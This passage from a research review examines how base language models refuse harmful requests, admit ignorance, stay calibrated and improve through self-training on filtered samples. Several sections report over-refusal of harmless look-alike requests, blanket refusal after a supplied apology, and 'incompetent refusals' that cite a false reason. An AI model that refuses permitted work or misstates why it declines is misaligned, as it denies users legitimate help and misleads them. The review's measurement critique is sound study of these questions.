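where P is its probability under the original model and Q its probability under the modified one. A response that the modified model is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of a success. The average over all samples then estimates the original model's rate. This matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and about 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000.

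In principle, researchers could estimate a base model's refusal rate in the same way by sampling from a version that refuses more often. They would need access to the model's parameters and a reliable verifier. The estimate could be too low if the base model refuses in wordings that the modified model rarely produces.

Even a precise rate for one prompt is little help in predicting the rates for others. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. They accurately forecast the worst rates in one set of prompts from another, but they had created the sets by randomly splitting 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so both contained versions of nearly all the same requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that direct estimates can supply better inputs for Jones and colleagues' forecasts,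 but these estimates do not make the tested queries more representative.

### Measured, bounded and model-dependent values

Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, the range the data allow, and forecasts from a fitted model as separate results. The table does this for a hypothetical test that draws 100 samples on each of 100 random prompts, 80 of which produce the behavior at least once.

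| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| pass@100 | 80% | Measured |
| pass@1,000 | 71% to nearly 100% | Bounded, with 95% confidence |
| pass@1,000 if failure falls as k^−0.35 | 91% | Model-dependent |
| pass@1,000 if failure falls as 1/k | 98% | Model-dependent |
| pass@1,000 if the other 20 prompts never show it | 80% | Model-dependent |

The lower bound is below the measured 80% because it allows for an unlucky choice of prompts. The last three values all lie within the bounds, and a graph that smoothly extended the measured curve to just one of them would hide how much that value depends on the assumption.

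A forecast is more credible if the same method has accurately predicted results that researchers later measured. For example, researchers could fit the curve to the first 100 samples per prompt, draw 1,000 samples per prompt on a random subset of the prompts, and publish the prediction error. Without such a check, a claim that a base model would overtake its trained version at 10,000 samples is an untested extrapolation, even if the curve matches every measured point up to 256 samples.

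## Do base models refuse harmful requests, and in the right places?

Many base models refuse some harmful requests when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. But in its comparison of base and chat models, the base models received only the instruction, which could be the start of almost any document.

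Kissane and colleagues (2024) instead wrote each request as the user's turn in a dialogue and let the base model write the assistant's reply. They tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat-trained versions refused 90%. These averages do not measure how often either group refuses harmless requests.

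Each model wrote only one response per request, with greedy decoding, so the 48% is neither a per-sample rate nor a pass@k score. If the first token decides whether a model refuses, a request it would refuse in 51% of samples counts as refused, while one it would refuse in 49% does not. Drawing a few samples per request might therefore have produced refusals on many of the remaining requests. Kissane and colleagues also counted only responses that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they probably missed refusals worded differently.

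### Differences between base models and between prompts

Refusal rates vary widely among base models. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a LLaMA model 47.5%, and a Ministral model 29.5%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that an OLMo base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, although every later checkpoint of that model refused nearly all of them.

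Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 99% | 1% |
| Instruct, after all post-training stages | 98% | 0% |

These results show that fine-tuning increased refusals mainly for harmful requests. It raised their refusal rate from 21% to 99%, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 370. If all requests within each group had the same refusal rate, applying that factor to the harmless requests would have raised their rate from 1% to about 79%, but it stayed at 1%. The base model already distinguished the two groups to some extent, since it refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

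Refusal rates can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia-12B, a base model trained on an older public collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. When they added a sentence describing an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused 100%, even though the sentence doesn't mention refusing. Without a refusal rate for harmless requests under the same description, we can't tell whether Pythia was refusing harmful requests in particular or refusing everything.

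### Refusals that come from weakness

Some of these refusals had little to do with harm. LLaMA 1 often replied that it did not understand the request or could not help, and Pythia did the same under the assistant description. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals". They avoid harm, and a phrase list counts them like any other refusal. But if the model would give the same reply to a harmless request of similar difficulty, the reply is not evidence that it recognizes danger. If the model could have carried out the request, its stated reason is also false, so the refusal is not honest.

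A model can have a high refusal rate simply because it is weak in the language of the prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model refused all 500 harmful prompts it was given in Hausa, a West African language. But the judge model rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the researchers found that the tested model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. For safety, the judge only labeled each response safe or unsafe, so garbled text could pass as a refusal.

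The same model had a false refusal rate of only 9.6% on harmless prompts, but this is unreliable evidence that it is highly selective. The judge sorted responses to these prompts into helpful, partly helpful and refused, and could put garbled text in the middle category. The published figures are also inconsistent. If 9.6% of responses were refusals and the rest were at least partly helpful, the helpfulness score would be at least 45%, but the paper reports 25.6%.

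The model that Lemofouet and colleagues call the untuned base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained. The result therefore does not show how often a true base model refuses, although tests of base models can have the same scoring error.

### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

To measure context-appropriate use, an experimenter compares the per-sample refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate on harmless requests that resemble them.

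Du and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A model could do well on that comparison by refusing any request that contains an alarming word. Harmless requests that contain such words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", test whether the model can distinguish an alarming word from a harmful purpose.

Wang and colleagues, whose opening-token experiments improved Olmo-3-7B's math scores, also tested the model's refusals on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe look-alikes. They drew eight responses to each and had a judge model classify them. Without supplied opening tokens, the base model refused in 56.3% of responses to the unsafe requests and 5.5% of responses to the look-alikes. This is good evidence that the model's refusals depend on the kind of request even before post-training.

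The sampling settings may exaggerate that selectivity. Wang and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which can hide rare refusals, so sampling at temperature 1 without truncation might reveal more refusals of harmless requests.

Counting a prompt as refused if any of its samples contains a refusal would hide the difference between the two groups. The table shows this effect, assuming every request in a group has that group's average refusal rate.

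| Samples per request | Unsafe requests with at least one refusal | Safe look-alikes with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 256 samples, this model would look the same as one that refuses everything. Refusal rates vary across real requests, so coverage of the look-alikes would probably rise more slowly than in the table. If all the refusals came from a few look-alikes, coverage could stay low even with many samples. But without truncation every request has some chance of a refusal, so coverage in both columns approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

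The comparison between harmful and harmless requests should use each request's refusal rate, which extra samples estimate more precisely. Counting a helpful answer as the success on harmless requests does not solve the problem, because a model that refused a harmless request 99% of the time would still have about a 92% chance of giving at least one helpful answer in 256 samples.

Studies that test for refusals by sampling each prompt repeatedly tend to use instruction-tuned models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four such models, varying temperature and random seed. The eight responses per request from Olmo-3-7B are closer to the tests in mathematics, but they are too few to show that refusal is absent from the model's output distribution.

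### Opening words and refusal

The first few tokens of a response strongly affect whether Olmo-3-7B refuses. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with different openings supplied, including an apology and the opening that had improved the model's reasoning on math problems.

| Supplied opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Apology | 99.4% | 89.1% |
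| Reasoning opening | 81.9% | 4.2% |

When its response began with a supplied apology, the model refused almost everything. Part of this effect may come from the judge, which read the supplied words along with the model's own. With other openings, the model refused fewer unsafe requests and gave more harmful responses than with no opening.

The model separated unsafe from benign requests more sharply in its own openings than in its continuations of a supplied apology. When Wang and colleagues searched for likely openings, the apology ranked sixth on a set of unsafe prompts and outside the top 20 on a set of benign ones. Much of the model's selectivity may therefore lie in whether it apologizes at all, since it tends to refuse whatever the request once the apology is supplied.

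The reasoning opening made Olmo-3-7B's refusals more selective. After this opening, the model usually discussed the request before answering, and the share of harmful responses to unsafe requests fell from 27.3% to 0.2%. In two Qwen3 base models, however, the same opening reduced refusals of unsafe requests. Olmo-3-7B can therefore refuse more selectively than it usually does, but the opening is not a general method for finding such behavior in base models.

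The judge also labeled refusal and harm separately. The two labels did not always match, so neither can substitute for the other. When no opening was supplied for the response, about 38% of the responses that did not refuse an unsafe request were still harmless.

### Assistant text in the pretraining data

One objection to all these results is that recent base models may have learned refusals from chatbots. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and developers now add synthetic text and instruction data to pretraining. Qwen2's pretraining data, for example, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, according to its technical report. Qwen 1.5's developers disclosed less, but may have done something similar. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that researchers cannot rule out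 that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs.

Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence for Olmo-3-7B. They collected 1,800 documents from its pretraining and mid-training sources containing paragraphs that open with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they supplied the apology, the model's internal activity also became more similar to its activity on such documents.

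A base model that learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts may be copying the results of another model's post-training. A sampling test can still correctly find that such a model refuses before its own post-training, but this possibility casts doubt on the further conclusion that refusals arise from ordinary human writing.

Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 partly to address this objection, because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia also refused some, though at a lower rate, and its training text dates from before assistant transcripts were common. Chatbot transcripts therefore cannot explain all base-model refusals. One of the researchers suspects that web text is full of people saying they can't help because they don't know how, which would fit the incompetent refusals in both models.

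LLaMA 1's refusals were mostly short and blunt, while those of the newer Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often resembled a chat model's. Ordinary text may be enough to teach a model to refuse requests, but polite refusals that cite harm may depend more on newer data. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chatbot text in the training data.

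Counting phrases in the training data could help settle the question. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) did this for statements in which models deny being conscious. Pythia's pretraining text predates most assistant transcripts, while OLMo 2's includes some. The usual denial was almost absent from both, but common in the much smaller sets of example conversations used for fine-tuning. The presence of transcripts in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that a base model learned any particular assistant phrase from them. Refusals may be different, and a similar count would show how often they appear in pretraining text.

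### Whether training builds on the same refusals

Researchers have also studied models' internal activity to see whether chat training strengthens the base model's existing refusals. They average this activity separately over harmful and harmless requests and call the difference between the two averages a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity should cause refusals, and removing it should prevent them.

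Kissane and colleagues found that refusal directions taken from chat models also affected refusals in the base versions. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, which suggests that the base and chat models refuse in similar ways. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction produced refusals, but removing it did not prevent them.

Du and colleagues tested the reverse, applying the base model's direction to the trained model. Removing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. In Gemma 2, removing the chat model's own direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%, while removing the base model's direction cut them to 87%. Post-training seems to have changed how refusal works in these two models, even though their base versions already refused some requests.

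Du and colleagues do not mention in their summary that Qwen 1.5 is an exception. Removing the base model's refusal direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% that remained after removing the chat model's own direction. Training therefore probably reuses the base model's refusals more in some models than in others. Refusal rates from sampling cannot show how much is reused, because two models can refuse equally often for different internal reasons.

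### Pretraining on safety data

Developers can also deliberately teach refusals during pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones to explain their risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which one person declines another's harmful request and explains why, then turned these conversations into educational texts. They also marked unsafe passages with a special tag.

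A 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained with these methods completed 11% of harmful prompts in a harmful way (its attack success rate), compared with 44% for a standard base model. The prompts were the beginnings of harmful texts, because a base model is better at continuing a text than at following instructions. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the model refused, since it could also have changed the subject or written nonsense.

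Maini and colleagues added the types of data one at a time to find out which mattered. They tested each model after instruction tuning and further training on math problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal conversations | 25.1% |
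| Adding moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering out unsafe text made the final model slightly less safe, while adding refusals and explanations made it safer. These results don't support the idea that filtering Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text made refusals more likely by removing examples of people complying with harmful requests. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from a small model after two further rounds of training.

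Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested base models directly, sampling five responses per prompt. They started adding safety data at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. The models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. But every other model had seen refusal conversations, so the experiment shows that filtering alone works less well than adding safety data. It doesn't show that filtering is worse than using unfiltered text.

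In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead used short safety labels, inserting a "Safe" or "Unsafe" verdict after every passage of pretraining text and ending the document after an unsafe one. In their tests, the attack success rate was 9.9% for a standard base model and 2.9% and 1.0% for two base models with safety measures in pretraining. A model trained on these labels can stop partway through a harmful response without openly refusing or giving a reason.

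The evidence on whether safety training causes refusals of harmless requests is mixed. The introduction to *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest problem with unnecessary refusals, but its results section reports none on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM, the model released with that paper, refuses too many benign requests. A model could have a lower attack success rate because it recognizes harmful requests better or because it refuses more often in general, and only its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can distinguish the two.

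## Do base models admit ignorance when they should?

A base model's answers are good evidence of which questions it can answer, but there is much less evidence that it says "I don't know" to the others. A verifier can check a math answer without considering which model wrote it, but "I don't know" is a common phrase that is honest only when the model lacks the answer, so the verifier also has to estimate what that model knows.

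### A model that says it at random

Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 5% of its responses, whatever the question. On a question it can't answer, the chance of at least one admission in 100 samples is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

That looks like near-perfect honesty, but the figure is the same for questions the model can answer.

Selecting the best sample can hide a model's failure to recognize what it doesn't know. Suppose the model can't tell which questions it can answer, but a verifier has a list of them. The verifier accepts a correct answer to the questions on the list and "I don't know" to the rest. Keeping one accepted response per question produces a set of responses that looks almost perfectly honest, but only because the verifier used its list to choose them.

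As with refusals, the test needs control questions, and here they must be questions that this particular model can answer.

### Finding out what a model knows

Researchers can estimate a model's knowledge by asking it the same question repeatedly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorts facts this way into four groups for a given model, from "HighlyKnown" to "Unknown". After fine-tuning, the model answered more than 95% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly and did worst on the Unknown ones, which suggests that the labels reflect what the model knows.

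One method in *R-Tuning* (2023) needs no answer key. It asks a question k times and computes the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ fⱼ ln fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the share of responses that give answer j. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and ln k if they all differ. A model that always repeats the same mistake also has zero entropy, so a test of honesty should use an answer key where one exists.

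The labels are reliable only if each question is sampled enough times. Ten wrong answers in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, while 100 lower that limit to 3%. Questions with intermediate success rates fit neither label, so an experimenter can leave them out or set a threshold in advance.

The prompt used to label which questions a model knows should also require an answer. Otherwise each "I don't know" will count as evidence that the model lacks the answer, so a model that says it often will seem to know less than it does, and its admissions of ignorance will seem more justified than they are. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the test twice. The model may decline questions in the first run, but must answer those same questions in the second.

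Each model needs its own labels, even if two models share pretraining. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that a base model completing text scored 0.116 higher on factual recall than its instruction-tuned version did through a chat interface. Facts that the base model could recall became very rare in the tuned model's output, so "I don't know" could be true of one model and false of the other on the same question.

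### Comparing models at the same overall rate

If questions are labeled as known or unknown, an experimenter can measure how often each model says "I don't know" to each kind. Comparing these rates directly can still mislead, because post-training may change how often a model admits ignorance without making it better at choosing when to do so. The table gives a hypothetical example with equal numbers of known and unknown questions.

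| Model | Unknown questions | Known questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Post-trained | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Base, with the odds multiplied by 13 | 59% | 21% | 40% |

The base model was already nearly as selective about when to say "I don't know" as the post-trained model, and post-training mostly made it say the phrase more often. Post-training seems to have widened the gap between the two kinds of question from 8 points to 40, but multiplying the base model's odds of saying "I don't know" by 13 on every question gives almost the same result.

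Another option is a measure that depends only on how a model ranks the questions. One is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown question has a higher rate of "I don't know" than a randomly chosen known one, counting ties as half. The model that says "I don't know" 5% of the time scores 50%, the same as chance. Pan and colleagues propose a related measure, the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. When they used four prompts to make models more or less cautious, the refusal rate varied by 39% of its mean on average, but the index by only 9%.

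Training for caution can change how often a model abstains without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain, and found that they correctly abstained more often but attempted fewer answerable questions. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. On the questions it still attempted, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from. If the extra abstentions had fallen mainly on questions it would have got wrong, that figure should have risen. Both models had already received post-training, so this result is a reason to match abstention rates when comparing models, but it is not evidence about base models.

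### Calibrated answers

The best evidence that base models have usable uncertainty comes from the probabilities they assign to their answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. Those predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training with reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

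In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this to open questions by repeated sampling. They drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses named Paris, the confidence was 70%. Across four sets of trivia and math questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

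Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining works. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them. It would predict text better if it lowered the probability of its favorite answer on those questions, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. That is harder when it reasons at length first, and base models that did so on math problems were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

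The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned on example answers was better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences. Unlike preference training, fine-tuning on example answers still rewards accurate prediction of text.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar change on 22,267 factual queries. Base models made high-confidence errors on only 0.2 to 0.5% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.8 percentage points before post-training to 26.2 afterward. *BaseCal* (2026) uses this difference to correct a post-trained model's confidence with signals from its base model.

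By contrast, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration gaps above 30 points on math reasoning in what it calls base models, mostly from overconfidence, which RLVR made worse. The conflict with other results would be smaller if "base" only meant "before RLVR" and these models had already received some post-training. Either way, good calibration on short factual answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on long reasoning.

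### Why a calibrated model still guesses

A calibrated model can be wrong almost every time and never output "I don't know." Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its confidence in any date is 1 in 365, which is exactly how often it will be right. A user who read one response would see a definite date, while an experimenter who drew 50 samples could tell from their disagreement that the model lacked the information.

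In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining tends to produce such errors even when the training text contains none. They use the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and false ones, treating a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. The model's rate of false output then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 · (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

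Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to false statements, which is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. If no pattern in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, the sorting error is large and so is the rate of false output. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

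A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict text poorly. Pretraining teaches a model to predict when a writer would say "I don't know", not to say it when the model itself lacks the answer. Biographies almost always state a birth date, so pretraining favors continuing one with some date, even if the model can't determine which date is right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and evaluation preserve the habit of guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. Pass@k with an answer key has the same bias, because "I don't know" counts as a failed attempt.

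They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The same target could define "known" in a sampling test, if the experimenter first measures how often the model's answers to each question are correct.

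### What base models say in words

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn many samples per question from a base model and counted how often it said "I don't know". Pan and colleagues counted refusals in 100 samples per question but didn't identify any of their models as a base model. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) drew ten samples per question from a chat model.

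The closest measurement is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as a math problem with a missing number. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 abstained when they should have. Tülu 3 is a separate series built on the same base models.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
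|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 49% |
| Instruct | 66% | 64% |
| Tülu 3, after example answers | 43% | 57% |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 53% | 67% |
| Tülu 3, after RLVR | 51% | 66% |

The base models' scores are surprisingly high, but they are weak evidence of honesty. Each model wrote one response per question, and the judge counted any caveat, request for clarification or correction of the question as abstention. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the model should abstain, so the judge may account for some of the models' apparent ability to tell when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues checked the judge by hand only on responses from two post-trained models. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model notices a faulty question rather than whether it recognizes that it lacks a particular fact.

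The wording of a prompt can also produce admissions of ignorance. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions. Three post-trained models chose it on 34.5% of the questions that had an answer and 85.1% of those that did not. They chose an unrelated word such as "Triangular" almost as often. Without the third option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had skipped. Assuming they guessed at random between the two remaining options when they didn't know the answer, they knew the answers to about 32% of those questions.

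Ling and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4. Among the smaller models, the tuned versions chose "Unknown" on answerable questions more often than the base versions did, but among the larger models there was almost no difference. An experimenter testing a base model this way could include a meaningless option as a control.

Training can quickly make a base model say "I don't know" more often. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) told models to say this if they didn't know the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the four models, two of them base models, said it on at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average. After ordinary training on math problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B said it on about 1%. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the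 phrase on those, the model said it on 81% of unanswerable math word problems and 94% of unanswerable factual questions.

The math result shows that the model admits ignorance selectively, because the same model still solved 88% of ordinary grade-school problems and so could have said "I don't know" to at most 12% of them. Shi and colleagues report no such control for factual questions, so the 94% could come from the model saying "I don't know" to most factual questions, including ones it could answer.

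Two studies suggest that a base model can already have the information it needs to admit ignorance, even if it rarely does so, and that post-training can teach it to use that information. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in the internal activity of base Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it decline almost every question, and removing that direction greatly reduced its refusals. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers measured how well a model knew the answer to each training question, then trained it to express uncertainty on those it knew poorly. On new questions, the better the original model had known the answer, the less often the trained model said "I don't know".

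## What does training a base model on its own filtered samples show?

A sampling test can show that a base model sometimes refuses a request or admits ignorance, but not whether the model could easily learn to do so reliably. To test that, a researcher can sample the base model on a set of prompts, keep only the responses that show the behavior, fine-tune the model on them, and measure the behavior on new prompts.

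Success in this test shows more than a rare pass does. The base model wrote every training response, and people contributed only the prompts and the filter, so the model can't have learned something new from a stronger model's text, as it might in distillation. Luck also matters less. A model that guesses among 30 possible answers can get an excellent pass@256, but its lucky guesses have nothing in common that would help with new problems, so training on them should leave its accuracy on those problems near 1 in 30.

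Refusals generalize to new prompts much more easily. A model fine-tuned only on refusals may learn to refuse everything, even if it produced the original refusals at random. The training set therefore also needs helpful answers to harmless requests, and the test needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### STaR and its successors

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of the method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, ten example questions with worked reasoning, then had it write reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 five-option commonsense questions. They kept the responses with correct answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the new model to write the next round of responses. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

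STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on held-out questions from 36.6% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the correct answers alone gave 60.0%, which suggests that training on the model's own reasoning helped. But when Zelikman and colleagues left the ten worked examples out of the prompts during fine-tuning, STaR reached only 60.9%. Much of its advantage over answer-only training therefore depended on including those examples.

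With STaR, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and removing the hint before training. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, but it makes the method a less clean test of the base model, which might never write such reasoning without the hint. In their most striking result, which also used hints, the model solved many additions of 9- and 10-digit numbers after training only on shorter ones. Without hints, GPT-J usually did poorly on numbers of one length until it did well on numbers one digit shorter. GPT-2, a weaker model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

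Two methods replaced the answer key with a reward model, which scores responses by predicting human judgments of them. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one, and repeated the process. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) kept all sampled translations scoring above a threshold and raised the threshold as training went on. ReST started from a model already trained on human translations and kept those translations in the training data. RAFT's main experiments also started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning.

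One RAFT experiment used a base model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on conversations that call for helpful and harmless replies. After the model was trained on selected responses of its own, its average reward on new prompts rose from −1.23 to 0.21. In the same dataset, the replies that human raters had rejected averaged 0.16, and those they had preferred averaged 1.87. The base model learned to give better replies from its own text, but we can't tell from an average reward whether it refused anything. The experiment also used the same reward model to select the training data and to score the result.

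Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest variant, uses a single round of sampling and training. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples in which the accepted solutions reach the same answer by different calculations, and describes them as similar in quality to human-written ones. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran several rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models, drawing 32 solutions to each math problem and keeping at most ten correct ones. Later variants also use incorrect solutions. V-STaR, one of the successors listed in *RL-STaR* (2024), trains a verifier on both kinds.

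### What the filter adds

The model writes all the training text, but the filter adds information by choosing which responses to keep. A filter that accepts 1 output in 64 adds up to 6 bits per training example, or up to 30,000 bits over 5,000 examples.

The bits the filter adds can contain the very behavior the test is meant to detect. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A filter that keeps only refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones creates a training set in which every request is handled correctly. The filter supplies 3.3 bits for each refusal it keeps and about 0.15 bits for each answer. If the fine-tuned model then distinguishes new harmful requests from new look-alikes, the network can evidently learn to recognize the difference. But the base model refused both kinds equally often, so the fine-tuned model learned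 to act on the difference from the filter.

Filtering can also train a behavior away. A filter that uses an answer key removes every "I don't know", so a model trained only on the remaining samples learns to always give an answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often makes calibration much worse. To train honesty, the filter would have to keep "I don't know" responses to the questions that particular model can't answer.

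Responses that the verifier wrongly accepts also become training data. If a behavior appears in 1 of 1,000 responses, a 1% false-positive rate would make about nine in ten training examples wrong. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar problem when they sampled at higher temperatures to get more correct answers. More of the correct answers came with bad reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse.

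### How repeated rounds compound the selection

Several rounds of selection can make a model's outputs very different from the base model's. Let F be the probability that one response from the base model scores below some value. The best of 64 responses scores below that value only if all 64 do, which has probability F⁶⁴. If fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of these best responses exactly, the next round starts from F⁶⁴ and ends at F to the power 64². After five rounds the exponent is 64⁵, or 1,073,741,824.

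Under ideal training, then, five rounds of best-of-64 have the same effect as choosing the best of about a billion responses from the original model. A response can become up to a billion times as likely, which corresponds to 30 bits of selection. The experimenter draws only 320 samples per prompt, and 320 samples from the original model would almost never include a response that good. Training a model only on its own samples therefore does not keep it near its original output distribution, because by the fifth round the samples come from a model that four rounds of selection have already changed.

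Retraining from the original parameters in every round does not stop selection from accumulating, because the latest model still generates the next round's training data. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes methods that restart this way, as STaR does, from those that continue training the latest model. Restarting does limit side effects. Singh and colleagues found that both approaches did about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but restarting transferred much better to a different benchmark.

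Once every response to a prompt passes, a pass-or-fail filter no longer removes any of them. Further rounds of training then help only if the model starts to succeed on prompts where it used to fail, as GPT-J did when it progressed from shorter to longer sums.

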